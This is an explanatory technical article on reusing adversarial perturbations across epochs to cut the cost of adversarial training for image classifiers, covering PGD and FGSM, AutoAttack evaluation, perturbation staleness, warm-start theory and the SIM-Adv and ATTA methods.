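# Reusing adversarial perturbations across epochs in adversarial training

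## What makes adversarial training expensive?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Before each update of the model's weights, an attack algorithm slightly alters the training inputs to increase the model's error as much as possible, and the model then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers have developed the method mainly on image classifiers. It has held up where most other defences failed, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, argue that the open problem is the amount of computation it requires. The attack runs again each time the model trains on an example, and training passes over the whole dataset many times (each pass is an epoch). One family of methods reduces this computation by saving the alteration to each example from one epoch and starting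 the next epoch's attack from it, so the attack needs fewer steps.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input x plus a small perturbation δ that makes the model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows a well-known case in which a change too small to see altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a picture. Another network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of the examples built this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

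The budget ε sets how large the perturbation δ may be. Most work on images limits the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means the attack may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Common budgets are 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 4/255 or 2/255 for the photographs of ImageNet. Some researchers limit the overall Euclidean length of δ instead. Johnson and Rim think the customary budgets have grown well past the point where a person would notice the change. Robustness figures are comparable only when they use the same ε and the same way of measuring δ.

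### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, (x, y) for an input and its correct label from the data distribution D, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed, as an attacker would. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to make the average of those worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of examples and performing an ordinary weight update on the perturbed batch.

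An exact solution would be valuable because a model with a tiny worst-case loss on every input would have no adversarial examples within the budget. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the optimal perturbation for a deep network is NP-hard, so every implementation approximates it. They also explain why adversarial training can't simply alternate one step down in θ with one step up in δ, as an algorithm can in a plain min-max problem with one δ. In adversarial training the maximum is inside the average, so each example has a different best perturbation and needs its own search. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each epoch involves 50,000 small optimisation problems, and the model changes after every batch.

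### One step or many

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and how quickly the loss would rise. FGSM uses only the direction (the sign) and moves every pixel by the full ε. This would be the best possible perturbation if the loss were linear in the input within the budget. Real losses are nonlinear, so a full-size step can overshoot the points where the loss is highest.

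Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, xᵗ is the perturbed input after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the budget around the clean image x. For the pixel-wise budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its clean value. If a pixel starts at 100, with ε at 8 levels and α at 2, five steps in the same direction would take it to 110, but the projection keeps it at 108. PGD-k is PGD with k such steps.

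The attack also needs a starting point x⁰. A fresh attack begins either at the clean image or at a random point near it, with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε for each pixel. The choice seems to matter little when the attack has enough steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, although the end points were far apart. They also found that the loss rises quickly and levels off after a few steps. A fresh attack repeats this rise from the start for every image in every epoch, and the resulting perturbation is used for only one weight update.

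### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack, for example PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. The choice of attack matters because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack overestimates it more. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient uninformative, which defeats an ordinary gradient attack without removing the adversarial examples.

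Plain PGD can also fail on models whose designers did not deliberately hide gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to stall at a mediocre value however many steps follow. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and the computer rounds it to exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy alone, but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks. Dividing that model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made a cross-entropy attack far more effective.

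The broader set is AutoAttack (AA in tables), which Croce and Hein built from four attacks that need no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, aimed at the cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm aimed at a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

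A test input counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. In 13 cases the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. Adversarially trained models held up better than most, but their robust accuracy also fell. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which trained on fresh PGD attacks, went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A model that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained with one-step attacks went from 46.06% to 43.21%, and one from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, went from 46.19% to 41.47%. The last two models had nearly equal reported accuracies but differ by almost two points under AutoAttack. Differences of a point or two between training methods that use less compute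 therefore deserve some suspicion when they are measured only with PGD-20.

### Where the time goes

Computing one input gradient takes a full forward pass through the network to get the loss and a full backward pass to get the gradient, the same as an ordinary weight update. PGD-k adds k of these pairs to each update, so a batch takes about k + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, according to Shafahi and colleagues. In their CIFAR-10 timings, training with PGD-7 took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a factor of about seven.

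Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) timed the attacks and the weight updates separately in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They trained a wide residual network, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with one consumer graphics card and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Ordinary training took 55 minutes, and adversarial training with PGD-10 took 2,027 minutes. Computing the attacks took 1,813 of those minutes (89%), and updating the weights took the other 214. On MNIST, where adversarial training usually uses 40 attack steps, the attacks took 95% of the time and the whole run took about 99 times as long as ordinary training.

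The CIFAR-10 ratio of 37 is well above the 11 that the k + 1 rule predicts for ten steps. The weight updates alone took nearly four times as long as the entire ordinary run, and the likely reason is that the adversarial run went through more epochs before it converged. Inside the adversarial run the rule does better: one attack step cost about 181 minutes over the whole of training, a little less than the 214 minutes of weight updates. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of steps:

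| Attack steps per batch (k) | Training time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 93.18% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 785 | 89.95% | 41.38% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 85.24% | 43.55% |
| 10 | 2,027 | 87.49% | 47.07% |

Training time grows linearly, by about 177 minutes for each extra step, but the gains in robustness shrink. Going from one step to three added 19 points and took 350 more minutes, while going from five to ten added 3.5 points and took 887 more minutes. Most of the time spent on strong adversarial training therefore goes to the last few points of robustness, so the later steps are the obvious place to look for time savings.

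Absolute training times depend on the hardware, the network and the training schedule. Wong and colleagues cut PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 to 69 minutes by using a smaller network, a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic. The same changes also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training remains several times slower. On larger problems, the extra computation limits who can do adversarial training at all. Shafahi and colleagues note that two earlier ImageNet projects used 128 and 53 high-end GPUs.

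### Two ways to take fewer passes

"Free" adversarial training (Shafahi et al.) replays each batch several times in a row and updates both the weights and the perturbation with a single backward pass per replay. It divides the number of epochs by the number of replays, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

The other way is to train on one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point in the budget and timed it against the alternatives on the same machine. An epoch took 13 seconds with free training, 25 with FGSM and 105 with PGD-7, close to the 1:2:8 ratio of pairs of passes that the counting argument predicts. Free training's shorter epochs did not make it faster overall than PGD-7, because it needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy under PGD, while PGD-7 needed only 10. Both finished in about 17.5 minutes. FGSM needed 15 epochs and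 finished in 6.3 minutes, so only FGSM saved time over PGD-7 under this schedule.

FGSM training has a characteristic failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls suddenly to around zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. In a CIFAR-10 run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Newer one-step methods can also fail. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a variant with stronger random noise reached 74.86% clean accuracy on a set of medical images but only 1.90% under AutoAttack.

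## How long does a saved attack stay strong?

Saving a perturbation reduces computation only if it still fools the model when the image is next used, usually several hundred weight updates later. Staleness is the strength that a saved perturbation loses as the model changes. The evidence on staleness starts with transferability, the extent to which an attack computed on one model also fools another. Here the two models are checkpoints, the weights at two different points in the same training run.

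### Transfer between neighbouring checkpoints

Zheng and colleagues took the model at one epoch of adversarial training as the target and computed attacks on its checkpoints from the three preceding epochs. For comparison, they also computed attacks on three models of the same design that they had trained separately with other random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

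Zheng and colleagues reported two ratios. Error-rate transferability compares the number of adversarial examples that fool the target with the number that fool the source, the model on which the attack ran. Loss transferability compares the loss that the same examples cause on the two models. The paper's wording leaves it unclear which model's figure is the numerator, but the results make sense only if it is the target's, because the separately trained models scored lower than the neighbouring checkpoints. This also matches the definition in an earlier paper that Zheng and colleagues cite, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), which measured the share of examples made to fool one model that another model also misclassifies.

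On that reading, a score of 1 means that the attack lost nothing. All three neighbouring checkpoints scored above 0.93.

Even a perturbation with no effect would have an error-rate score well above zero, because models also misclassify some unaltered images. On a CIFAR-10 model like Zheng and colleagues' PGD-10 one, it would score about 0.24 (a 12.5% error rate on clean images divided by 52.9% under PGD-20). A score of 0.93 is far above that minimum, so the result still holds.

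Low scores for models trained from other seeds are expected after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well between two PGD-trained networks than between two ordinarily trained ones, and even less well when the networks are wide. But attacks can still transfer between networks with no shared history. When Papernot and colleagues trained five small networks on separate portions of MNIST, at least 49% of the adversarial examples made for one network fooled each of the others. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, started two networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after every training step. The directions began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy began to improve. Part of the transfer seems to come from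 the data and the rest from shared weights.

The part of a perturbation that transfers between networks may shrink as training goes on. In *Going Further* (2023), attacks computed on checkpoints of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 fooled ten other networks best at some point before the end of training. After that, transfer got worse while the ResNet-50's clean accuracy kept rising. This suggests that perturbations computed late in training are more specific to their own network. This matters less for reuse, because the next model is nearly the same network.

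The ratio compares an old attack's strength on the new model with its strength on the old model, but the relevant comparison for training is with a fresh attack on the new model. If the new model is easier to fool overall, the ratio can stay near 1 even though a fresh attack would do much better.

### Carrying one attack through several epochs

Zheng and colleagues closed that gap with a second experiment, which they call an accumulative attack. It works as follows:

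1. Take the checkpoints from m consecutive epochs, ending with the model under test.
2. Run k steps of PGD against the oldest checkpoint.
3. Use the result as the starting point for k steps against the next checkpoint, and continue in this way up to the last one.
4. Measure the loss on the last checkpoint, and find how many steps a fresh attack on that checkpoint needs to reach the same loss.

With m = 1, this is a fresh PGD-k attack. With larger m, most of the steps use gradients from earlier versions of the model, and only the last k use gradients from the model under test.

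With one step per epoch, the accumulated attack matched a fresh PGD-35 on MNIST after 40 epochs and a fresh PGD-12 on CIFAR-10 after 10 epochs. Old steps therefore strengthened the attack nearly as much as new ones, even on MNIST, where the oldest were 39 epochs old. Training computes only one new step per epoch, so by the k + 1 rule each batch needs two pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 36 pairs for a fresh PGD-35 and 13 for a fresh PGD-12.

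The CIFAR-10 result looks too good, since stale steps should not beat fresh ones. The likely reason is that the loss levels off after the first few steps of PGD. A tiny difference in loss then corresponds to several steps, so the equivalence to "12 steps" is imprecise. It is safer to conclude that both attacks had reached the flat part of the loss curve.

### A bound on the lost strength

For one image, let g be the gap between the highest loss any perturbation within the budget can reach and the loss of the saved perturbation. Suppose further training shifts the loss of every perturbation in the budget by at most D, up or down. The highest loss can then rise by at most D, and the saved perturbation's loss can fall by at most D, so the new gap is at most g + 2D.

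The new epoch's attack steps close part of this gap. If they leave a fraction q of it, with q below 1, the gap after the next epoch satisfies

$$g_{n+1} \le q\,(g_n + 2D)$$

Over many epochs the growth from drift and the shrinkage from new steps come into balance. Setting both gaps equal to g and solving gives the level at which the bound settles:

$$g_\infty \le \frac{2qD}{1-q}$$

Suppose that the clean image starts 1.0 below the best loss, that one attack step halves the gap (q = 0.5), and that D is 0.05. The first epoch's step brings the gap to 0.5. In the second epoch the drift widens it to at most 0.6 and the step halves it to 0.3. The following epochs give 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125, and the bound settles at 0.1. A fresh attack would need four steps to get below 0.1, and it would need them in every epoch. The table shows how this depends on D, with the same q and the same starting gap:

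| Drift per epoch (D) | Largest gap before the new step | Largest gap after it | Fresh steps needed to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the last row, the bound doesn't guarantee an advantage, because the saved perturbation may start as far from the best loss as the clean image does. The bound guarantees an advantage as long as 2D/(1 − q) is smaller than the gap at the clean image.

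The bound can overstate the effect of drift. If a weight change raises the loss of all perturbations equally, the gap stays the same, but D still includes the whole shift. But drift tends to weaken the saved perturbation in particular, because the model trains on it and that update is meant to lower its loss.

The assumption of a fixed q is the weaker one. The loss is not concave in the perturbation, so a gradient step isn't guaranteed to close a fixed share of the gap, or any of it. After a weight change, the saved perturbation may sit near a lower local maximum than a random start would have found, which is one reason to use resets, which discard the saved perturbations from time to time. Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD reaches nearly the same loss from many starting points eases this concern but doesn't remove it. Real attacks also slow down as they approach the best loss, so q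 rises towards 1. With q fixed at 0.5, one step per epoch would be guaranteed to match twelve fresh steps only if D were about 0.0001, which is hard to believe after a whole epoch of training. The match that Zheng and colleagues observed makes more sense if the later steps of a fresh attack gain very little.

### What happens between two visits

With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10 contains 391 weight updates, so two visits to the same image are 391 updates apart on average. Training code normally reshuffles the images every epoch, so the wait for a new attack ranges from 1 update, for an image in the last batch of one epoch and the first batch of the next, to 781, for an image in the first batch and then the last. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so with batches of 256 the average wait is about 5,000 updates.

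Each update moves the weights by roughly the learning rate times the gradient. If all 391 updates pointed the same way, the weights would move 391 times as far as in one update. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, the weights would move about 20 times as far (the square root of 391). Either way, a learning rate ten times higher moves the weights about ten times as far, and as long as the movement is small, D grows in proportion.

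The weights move more early in training, when the loss is falling fast, the gradients are large, and successive batches tend to push the weights in similar directions because the model is still learning the same basic distinctions from all of them. The total movement is therefore closer to the 391 end of the range. The saved perturbations are also weakest at this stage because they have had few steps. With a step size of ε/4 and one step per epoch, a pixel needs four epochs to get from its clean value to the edge of the budget.

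Short training schedules make perturbations harder to reuse for the same reasons. A 15-epoch run, like the one Wong and colleagues used for one-step training, visits each image only 15 times, so the model has to change a lot between visits to learn the task.

A sharp cut in the learning rate can make a whole set of saved perturbations stale at once, even if drift is slow before and after it. Many adversarial training schedules include such a cut partway through. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports that after the cut, the model correctly classified most of the adversarial examples from before it. The paper's explanation is that a small learning rate lets the model memorise fine details of the training images and draw more complicated boundaries close around them. Each update is smaller, but the updates change the model exactly where the saved perturbations sit. The finding covers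 the period around the cut, not ordinary neighbouring epochs, so it doesn't contradict the 0.93 that Zheng and colleagues measured.

### Measuring staleness during training

Nobody can compute the gap g exactly, because that would require knowing the best perturbation. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) uses a simple substitute, the share of training images that the attack fools, to track attack quality through training. A fall in this share can mean either that the attack has become weaker or that the model has become more robust.

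Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that avoids this confusion, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a perturbed image xᵏ and its clean version x⁰,

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle$$

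The first expression is the largest increase in loss that the gradient at xᵏ predicts for any move within the budget. The second gives the same value without a search. It is never negative, and it is zero when the gradient vanishes or when every pixel is already at the edge of the budget in the direction the gradient points. If the loss were concave in the input, the gap g could never exceed c. For a real network, c describes only the neighbourhood of xᵏ, so it can be small even when there is a better maximum elsewhere.

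FOSC can also be calculated pixel by pixel to show how a saved perturbation becomes stale. A pixel with change δᵢ and gradient hᵢ contributes |hᵢ| · (ε − δᵢ · sign(hᵢ)). If the pixel is at the correct edge, this is zero. If training has since reversed the sign of its gradient, the pixel is at the wrong edge and contributes 2ε|hᵢ|. This is twice what it would contribute at its clean value, so for that pixel the saved perturbation is a worse starting point than the clean image. With ε at 8 levels and steps of 2, the pixel needs eight steps to cross to the other edge, which takes eight epochs at one step per epoch. A pixel that starts clean needs four. Whether a saved perturbation helps therefore depends on how many pixels' gradients have reversed sign and how much those pixels matter to the loss. Tracking FOSC takes almost no extra computation in a method that reuses perturbations, because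 the first step of each new attack already computes the gradient at the saved point.

Wang and colleagues tested FOSC on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. They attacked the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC value, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased, the model's accuracy fell linearly and its loss rose linearly. They also followed 20 images through the steps of the attack. FOSC fell steadily towards zero for every image, while the loss levelled off at very different values from one image to another. The loss alone therefore can't show whether an attack on a particular image has finished, but FOSC can, at least locally.

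Wang and colleagues then measured FOSC at three points in a 120-epoch run. It was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so fresh PGD easily found nearly converged attacks early on and had more trouble later. Strong early attacks didn't help the model. Replacing PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved final robustness and raised the share of later attacks with a FOSC between 0 and 0.1 from under 30% to above 35%.

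Wang and colleagues found that weak attacks do no harm in the early epochs, which is when saved perturbations are weakest, so their result favors reuse. The comparison is inexact because their weak attack was a fresh FGSM step, which follows the current gradient, while a stale perturbation partly follows an old one. They also found that robustness depends on well-converged attacks in the later epochs. Saved perturbations have had many steps by then, but a learning-rate cut may undo some of that progress.

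### Warm and cold starts in two-level optimisation

Adversarial training is a form of bilevel optimisation, which has an inner and an outer problem. An inner search that begins from the previous inner solution, as when an attack reuses a saved perturbation, is called a warm start. One that begins from a fixed point, as a fresh attack does, is called a cold start.

Theory mostly favours warm starts. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) reports that, in both theoretical and empirical work, they significantly reduce the number of inner steps needed for a given accuracy. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2022), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, showed that the advantage is smaller than researchers had supposed. They studied inner problems where each step is guaranteed to shrink the distance to the solution by a factor q below 1. For these problems, the computation needed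 to reach a given accuracy grows at almost the same rate with cold starts as with warm starts. The remaining difference is in the constants. The bound for a cold start depends on the largest distance between the starting point and the solution during training, whereas the bound for a warm start depends only on the initial distance, which can be much smaller. The calculation above has the same structure, with the gap at the clean image in place of the largest distance.

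Warm starts also change the problem that the outer optimisation solves. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) distinguishes full warm starts, which run the inner search to convergence each time, from partial ones, which take only a few steps. It defines a warm-start equilibrium as a pair of outer and inner solutions where further inner steps don't change the inner solution, and the outer solution is the best response to it. In adversarial training, this would be a model whose saved perturbations have stopped changing. Before training reaches such a state, the result depends on the path it has taken. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) points out that each outer update under a warm start suits the inner state at that moment, and may not suit what a search from a cold start would find. The same paper argues that this is acceptable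 because a few steps from a cold start give very little information about the inner optimum. Because of the possible mismatch, a model trained on saved perturbations should be tested with fresh attacks.

Most of this theory assumes a single inner problem, solved again after every outer update. Adversarial training has a separate inner problem for each image and solves it only once per epoch. Grazzi and colleagues identify this as the weak point of warm starts, because the last solution may be too old to help. Two of their experiments show the effect of a solution's age.

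The first experiment used MNIST and an equilibrium model, a network that has to solve a small equation for each image. Each step shrank the error by at least half, and each visit to an image took two steps. Warm starts brought the optimisation closer to a solution than cold starts, but the advantage shrank with smaller batches because more updates passed between visits to the same image. Training and test accuracy were similar with and without warm starts.

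The second was a meta-learning experiment, in which a model learns from many small classification tasks. It trained on 50,000 tasks from a pool of 7.6 million, so no task came up more than three times in 6,250 updates. Warm and cold starts gave practically identical results. CIFAR-10 training lies between the two experiments, because an image waits 391 updates on average but returns in every epoch.

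A third experiment gives evidence about how many steps a warm start can replace. An attacker altered 9,000 of 45,000 MNIST training images to make a simple classifier as inaccurate as possible, and every method was allowed the same total number of gradient computations. The best warm-started methods took hundreds of inner steps per outer update and reduced test accuracy to 76.78% and 78.01%. The cold-started method reduced it to 78.05% with a similar number of steps. Warm-started methods that took a single inner step did much worse, leaving accuracy near 91%, or at 83% for a version that used exact gradients. The inner problem was to train a classifier from noisy samples, which is harder to solve in one step than finding a perturbation for one image. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the one-step equivalences that Zheng and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it shows that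 warm starting alone doesn't guarantee them.

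## How is one attack spread over many epochs?

An attack that needs ten steps can take one step in each of ten epochs while the model trains on the unfinished attack. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah described a method of this kind in June 2019, in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*. They extended it in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) under the name SIM-Adv, from "Single-Step Epoch-Iterative Method". Between the two papers, in December 2019, Zheng and colleagues published ATTA (Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples) and claimed to be the first to exploit the transfer of attacks between epochs. That claim is doubtful for the training method, because Liu's group had described carrying perturbations from epoch to epoch six months earlier, but it is fair for the measurement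 of transfer between checkpoints, which Liu's group had not done.

### Unfinished attacks are already useful

Liu and colleagues tested how small the steps need to be in the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the clean image. In the 2019 paper they trained classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and attacked them with N steps of size ε/N. Classifiers trained on clean images or on FGSM examples fell below 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, once N passed 4. For classifiers trained on BIM examples, the attack got only slightly stronger beyond about N = 5 on MNIST and N = 10 on Fashion-MNIST.

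They then stopped the attack partway. After about six of the ten steps, each of size ε/10, a BIM-trained classifier had already lost most of the accuracy it would lose in the full attack. The 2020 paper repeated the test with CIFAR-10 added and ran the attack for 30 steps, with a step size of ε/10 on the two greyscale sets and ε/7 on CIFAR-10. The error rate of the BIM-trained classifiers climbed steeply until about step 10 on the greyscale sets, where it reached about 80% of its final value, and until about step 7 on CIFAR-10, where it reached about 90%. It rose slowly afterwards. Steps 10 and 7 are when a pixel that always moves in the same direction first reaches the edge of the budget.

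Liu and colleagues concluded that training could use large steps and could use an attack's intermediate images without waiting for the last one. But both experiments ran each whole attack against a single fixed model. When the steps are spread over different epochs, each uses the gradient of a different model, and the experiments don't show that the steps still add up. Whether they do depends on how well attacks transfer between neighbouring checkpoints, which Zheng and colleagues measured later.

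### One step per epoch, then a reset

In SIM-Adv the attack on an image starts from the clean image x and takes one step per epoch:

$$\tilde{x}_{i+1} = \tilde{x}_i + \frac{\epsilon}{n_1}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_i, \tilde{x}_i, y)\big), \qquad \tilde{x}_0 = x$$

Here θᵢ is the weights when the image comes up in that epoch, and n₁ sets the step size. The model trains on the clean image and the new perturbed image, and the training program saves the perturbed image for the next epoch. After n₂ epochs it discards the saved images and starts again from the clean ones, so that the attack can adjust to long-term changes in the weights. Liu and colleagues write SIM(10,20) for a step of ε/10 and a reset every 20 epochs. Each batch takes as much computation as in FGSM training.

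The weakness of the scheme is that the model often trains on perturbations that are still small. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to make n₂ larger than n₁, which they call over-perturbation. The attack becomes strong at about step n₁, so with n₁ = n₂ = 10 the model meets a strong attack only in the last epoch of each ten. With n₂ = 20 it meets one in epochs 10 to 20. In general the share of epochs with a strong attack is

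$$\frac{n_2 - n_1 + 1}{n_2}$$

which gives 10% for SIM(10,10), 55% for SIM(10,20) and 90% for SIM(2,10), the setting that Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

Extra steps also give pixels time to move back from the wrong side. Liu and colleagues found evidence for this in ordinary multi-step training, where they started a 30-step attack from a random point and varied the step size. On Fashion-MNIST, training with steps of ε/30 gave a much less robust classifier than training with larger steps. They attribute this to random noise pushing some pixels the wrong way. A pixel that starts at −ε and should be at +ε has to move 2ε, and 30 steps of ε/30 take it only half that distance. A pixel in a saved perturbation has to move the same distance when its gradient changes sign, which takes 4 epochs with n₁ = 2 and 20 epochs with n₁ = 10. With n₁ = 10, a pixel that reaches the wrong edge may stay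 on the wrong side until the next reset.

### Does the total stay within the budget?

As printed, Liu and colleagues' formula does not appear to prevent over-perturbation. It clips only the single step to [−ε, ε], and a step of ε/n₁ is always inside that range, so the clipping does nothing. The only other limit keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Read literally, SIM(2,10) could move a pixel by 5ε, or 40/255 on CIFAR-10, and SIM(10,20) could move one by 0.6 on MNIST. A perturbation of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so the model would sometimes be training on images with no content.

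The rest of the paper suggests that the total perturbation stays within ε. Liu and colleagues define all their adversarial examples as lying inside the budget, and they describe the region that SIM-Adv searches as growing each epoch until it is as large as the budget. Their formula for BIM and for the attack of Mądry and colleagues has the same gap, although those attacks project the total perturbation after every step. The gap is most likely a slip in notation.

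The software they used doesn't establish whether the total perturbation stayed within its limit across epochs. They generated their attacks with CleverHans, an open-source attack library whose PGD code clips the total perturbation after every step. But it measures the total from the image the user passes in, which is also where the attack starts. If a program passed in last epoch's perturbed image, the permitted range would move with it, and the total could grow by up to one step every epoch. A correct version of SIM-Adv therefore has to keep the clean image as well and clip against it, a step the formula leaves out.

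### How SIM-Adv performed

In the 2019 tests, the reuse scheme (steps of ε/10, reset every 20 epochs) kept 94.04% accuracy on MNIST under a 30-step BIM attack, compared with 93.51% for full training on 30-step attacks and 2.13% for FGSM training. On Fashion-MNIST, reuse did worse than full training, with 66.03% against 70.75%. An epoch took 18.68 seconds with reuse, about 9% more than the 17.12 seconds with FGSM training, while full training took 142.37 seconds.

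The 2020 paper added CIFAR-10 and a comparison with the free training of Shafahi and colleagues. Like the 2019 paper, it included ATDA, a one-step method that adds loss terms to make the model respond similarly to clean and perturbed images. The table gives total training time on one consumer graphics card and accuracy under PGD from a random start, with 40 steps on the greyscale datasets and 20 on CIFAR-10.

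| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Free (10 replays) | 98.72% | 0.70% | 3.9 |
| | ATDA | 97.55% | 33.14% | 5.3 |
| | SIM(10,20) | 99.00% | 92.89% | 4.9 |
| | 30-step BIM | 99.01% | 94.15% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Free (10 replays) | 89.45% | 3.99% | 5.1 |
| | ATDA | 84.64% | 23.79% | 7.0 |
| | SIM(10,20) | 88.96% | 66.88% | 6.5 |
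| | 30-step BIM | 86.19% | 70.58% | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free (8 replays) | 73.96% | 38.63% | 432 |
| | ATDA | 89.11% | 8.32% | 550 |
| | SIM(2,10) | 77.21% | 43.78% | 445 |
| | 7-step BIM | 80.83% | 46.80% | 1,856 |

On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv cut training time by 76% compared with 7-step training, but lost three points of robust accuracy and nearly four points of clean accuracy. This 4.2-fold speed-up is close to the factor of 4 expected from the number of passes, since 7-step training needs eight pairs of passes per batch and SIM-Adv needs two. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 15 over 30-step training, but the measured speed-up is only 3. In the 2019 paper, the reuse scheme was 3.0 times as fast as 10-step training and 7.6 times as fast as 30-step training, so the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST times for BIM may come from 10-step runs. If so, the speed-up over 30-step training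 is larger than the table shows.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the result holds when the learning rate changes. With a smaller learning rate, ATDA's accuracy under a 30-step attack on MNIST fell from 54.75% to 1.23%, while SIM-Adv's accuracy under the 40-step attack rose from 90.11% to 92.89%.

The main limit of these results is the choice of test attacks. All the attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, and Croce and Hein found that such tests overestimate robustness. The table doesn't show whether SIM-Adv and full BIM training would lose the same amount of accuracy under AutoAttack. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2021) later published a peer-reviewed version of the paper with ImageNet experiments, in which they report that the method scales and beats other one-step methods.

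### The ATTA algorithm

At the end of the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues suggest taking two steps per epoch instead of one. ATTA already allowed for this, since it takes k steps per epoch, with k = 1 in ATTA-1 and k = 10 in ATTA-10. Unlike the SIM-Adv papers, Zheng and colleagues also dealt with the random changes that training programs make to images before each use.

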